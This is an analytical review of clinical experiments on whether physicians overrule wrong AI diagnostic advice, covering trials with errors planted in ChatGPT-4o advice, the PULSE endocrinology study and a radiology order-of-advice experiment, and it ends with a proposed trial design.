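To overrule wrong advice successfully, a clinician has to reject the AI's diagnosis and then find the correct one. To study this, some experiments planted errors in the advice, and others tracked each change of diagnosis. Most used only one format of advice, so they show more about overruling in general than about lists.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

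*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice alongside their usual resources. Half had access to the original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the vignettes. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

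The advice was a list of diagnoses. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes it as ChatGPT-4o's "differential diagnoses" but does not specify whether any diagnosis was marked as the most likely. The physicians named three diagnoses for each vignette, gave findings for and against each, and then chose the most likely.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
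|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice the average. On those three, the accuracy of the top diagnosis would have been about 29 points lower before adjustment and 37 points lower after it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

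The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may reflect the lack of correct advice. Their comparison group had correct advice, and no group worked without AI. Suppose that physicians on their own would have got the top diagnosis right 62% of the time in the three altered vignettes. Correct advice would have raised this to about 91%, and flawed advice would have left it unchanged. The trial would still have found a 29-point loss, even though the flawed advice had not lowered accuracy.

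Other experiments show that wrong advice can be worse than none. In the study by Tschandl and colleagues, falsified probabilities made raters less accurate than they were alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7%. When explanations were added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

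The Lahore trial's scores also don't measure how often physicians overruled wrong advice. A physician who rejected a flawed diagnosis and chose another wrong one could score no better than a colleague who copied it. The most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis among the three earned only one. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had allowed at most two points for the top diagnosis. A physician who listed the correct diagnosis but ranked a wrong one above it would therefore lose many more points under the 18-point scoring than under the earlier version.

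### Warnings about the AI's accuracy

The same group designed a 2026 trial to test whether warnings help physicians reject wrong advice. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists a planned enrolment of 50 physicians with at least 10 hours of training. All diagnose six vignettes with the same advice from ChatGPT, which contains deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. Half also see two kinds of warning: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown at the top of the panel, and a coloured signal for each vignette.

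Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average sets the signal's colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Both groups read the same errors, so any difference between them should come from the warnings. This avoids the main weakness of the 2025 trial. But the same physicians see both warnings, so the design can't separate their effects.

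A red signal can also appear when the advice is probably right. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets were 90% and the three models' ratings were 95%, 90% and 82%, the average rating would be 89% and the signal would be red. Physicians who rejected advice because of a red signal might discard many correct diagnoses. The warnings could improve results on the flawed vignettes and worsen them on the sound ones, and an average over all six would not show this difference.

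The signal would be harder to act on with a list than with a single suggestion. It applies to the advice as a whole, so a physician who sees a red signal next to five diagnoses doesn't know whether to consider the second or reject all five. A separate figure for each diagnosis, like the multiclass probabilities in the dermatology experiments, would help with that decision.

### Diagnoses corrected and spoiled

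Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes itself. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors reacted to a model's own errors. Their program, PULSE, generates a list of diagnoses eight times and merges the results into ten candidates. It then searches the medical literature for evidence on each candidate and gives doctors both a primary diagnosis and a ranked differential.

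Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 endocrinology cases, read PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. Each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. The doctors also replaced some correct diagnoses with wrong ones from PULSE. Huang and colleagues describe such switches as rare, and the corrections outweighed them for all five doctors.

The researchers calculate net benefit as the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected minus the share of right diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. A positive net benefit does not guarantee more correct diagnoses, because the two shares refer to different groups of cases. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90 of 100 cases correctly before seeing the AI's advice, then corrects 40% of her wrong diagnoses and changes 10% of her right ones to wrong ones. Her net benefit is 30 percentage points, but she has corrected 4 diagnoses and lost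 9, so her total of correct diagnoses falls to 85.

| Cases | Right before advice | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 difficult cases | 40 | 24 | 4 | 60 |
| 100 routine cases | 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

The net benefit is 30 percentage points in both rows, but the doctor becomes less accurate on the routine cases. Huang and colleagues chose cases like those in the upper row, with many rare diseases and much room for correction. A clinic would need a lower rate of spoiled diagnoses to benefit from using PULSE for everyday patients.

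PULSE also tended to err by giving rarer or more elaborate explanations than the evidence supported. For example, it misdiagnosed familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, as its more severe homozygous form. It was also prone to suggest cancer when a patient's high calcium came from prolonged immobility. A doctor can often correct this kind of error by choosing a simpler, related diagnosis, and a list could make that easier if it included that diagnosis.

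### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Huang and colleagues also had three other junior specialists and three residents use PULSE while they read the cases, without first giving their own diagnosis. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring doctor in each group.

| Doctors | When they saw PULSE's output | First diagnosis correct | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
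| Five specialists | After their own diagnosis | 47.6–56.1% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Three specialists | From the start | 45.1–59.8% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Three residents | From the start | 48.8–62.2% | 0.39–0.75 |

Doctors who answered before seeing PULSE's advice were about as accurate as those who saw it first, but their final answers were closer to PULSE's. Huang and colleagues conclude that advice makes doctors converge on the AI's view when it comes late but preserves their independence when it comes early. This is surprising, since anchoring should be stronger when the AI's answer comes first.

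The correlations are a poor measure of independence. They appear to compare whether the doctor and PULSE were each right, not whether they gave the same diagnosis, so two different wrong diagnoses would count as agreement. Among the doctors who answered first, only one of the two was right in 6.1% to 14.6% of cases. If each is right about half the time, those percentages imply correlations of roughly 0.88 and 0.71, almost exactly the published range. Both were wrong in 39.0% to 42.7% of these doctors' cases, and the correlations can't show how often the doctor had overruled PULSE in them. The groups were also made up of different people, so personal habits may explain much of the difference between them.

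A more closely matched experiment found the opposite. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI scored every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

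Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference met the researchers' lenient threshold for significance (one-sided P = 0.07). It came almost entirely from less serious findings. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of what the AI showed.

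Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings that scored just under the 60% cut-off for a flag and 48% of those that scored just over it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. The scores on either side of the cut-off barely differed, so the flag itself probably caused much of the jump. Listing a diagnosis first might have a similar effect when the top two probabilities are almost equal, though this experiment didn't include a ranking.

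Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not make radiologists better at telling good advice from bad. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was wrong about one of these, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice before answering. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91%. After seeing the advice, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

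By contrast, the specialists who used PULSE corrected more than a third of their wrong diagnoses. They had fewer answers to reconsider, often faced unfamiliar diseases, and received evidence along with PULSE's diagnosis. The radiologists had 33 findings to review on each image and received only a score and a flag. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect clinicians against wrong advice mainly when they are confident or when revising is tedious, and in those conditions they will also reject good advice.

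The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that early advice increases deference. When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation before answering, the share classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher than when they answered first. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so this difference amounts to three or four people, and the measure of deference was weak.

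*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics of the study *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, presents the order effect as a weak point in physicians' resilience. The data are too limited to support such a firm claim, but they justify testing the order again with many more wrong suggestions per physician, especially since early lists helped the general practitioners in the British trial.

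### Does a list make overruling easier or harder?

A list could make its first item easier to reject. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" has to think of an alternative before she can overrule it, but if the list also includes "pulmonary embolism", she already has one. However, a list could make it harder to reject everything the AI offers. To give a diagnosis that isn't on a list of five, the doctor has to dismiss all five candidates, some with plausible reasons attached, and think of a sixth.

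Both effects could occur in the same experiment, and the scoring rule would determine which one the researchers reported. The following invented results show 300 answers from clinicians who saw a list of five diagnoses.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Chose the first item | Chose a lower item | Chose a diagnosis not listed | Overruling if only the first item counts | Overruling if any item counts |
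|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 8 | 4 | 12% | 4% |
| Lower on the list | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Not on the list | 55 | 30 | 15 | 45% | 15% |
| All cases | 193 | 78 | 29 | 36% | 10% |

If other clinicians saw only the first item and overruled it 35% of the time when it was wrong, the list would seem to make clinicians more willing to overrule wrong advice under the first-item rule (50% and 45% overruled) but much less willing under the any-item rule (10% and 15%). The any-item rule also exaggerates the list's influence, because a clinician who ignores the AI is more likely to match one of five diagnoses by coincidence than a single suggestion.

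Neither rate shows whether overruling helped. In the third row, the first-item rule counts 30 answers as overruling even though the clinicians just replaced one of the AI's wrong diagnoses with another. Only the 15 answers from outside the list could have been correct.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a list makes it harder for clinicians to reject everything the AI offers. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, physicians with a list wrote fewer diagnoses from outside it than those without one, and they made commission errors in about one answer in seven. But the trial had no single-suggestion group, and a single suggestion would also have swayed some answers. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list than as a single suggestion, though the wrong lists and wrong single suggestions concerned different patients. The checklist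 experiment by Kämmer and colleagues found little harm when the correct diagnosis was missing from the checklist, but the students knew that it might be.

There is less evidence that a list makes a wrong first item easier to reject. When the probabilities were falsified, raters did worse than they had alone, even though the correct diagnosis was still on the screen. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to decide whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer from the AI automatically had the right one. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with a written one. Knowing the alternative was not enough for people who couldn't judge between the two. Clinicians can judge better, and a list should help most when the correct diagnosis is a close second with reasons in its favour, which neither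 experiment tested.

### A trial that could separate the two effects

A trial could measure both effects by preparing several versions of the advice for each patient. The single suggestion would always match the first item on the corresponding list.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Single suggestion | List | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The correct diagnosis | The correct diagnosis, then four wrong ones | Does the list draw clinicians away from a right answer? |
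| Third | A wrong diagnosis | The same wrong diagnosis, with the correct one in third place | Does an alternative make the first item easier to reject? |
| Not on the list | The same wrong diagnosis | The same wrong diagnosis, then four other wrong ones | Does the list stop clinicians from looking elsewhere? |

Each clinician would see each patient only once, with a randomly chosen version. Every patient would then contribute to every row, so difficult cases could not be concentrated under one format, as they may have been in the radiology experiment. A group without AI would show how often clinicians reach the same wrong diagnoses on their own. The researchers would record whether each answer was the first item, a lower item or something else, and whether it was correct, so readers could apply either scoring rule.

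The wrong diagnoses in a study should come from a model's real errors, because clinicians may dismiss random ones too easily. Wrong advice also should not be too common. In the 2025 Lahore trial, half of the vignettes in one group had flawed advice, and clinicians who notice such a high error rate may become more suspicious than they would be in practice. Groh and colleagues found that doctors accepted the same suggestions less often after working with a less accurate AI.

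Such a trial would need about 370 answers per format in each row of the table to detect a rise in overruling from 35% to 45% with 80% power, and more if answers from the same clinician tend to be alike. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in the 2025 Lahore trial could give at most 66 answers to the altered vignettes.
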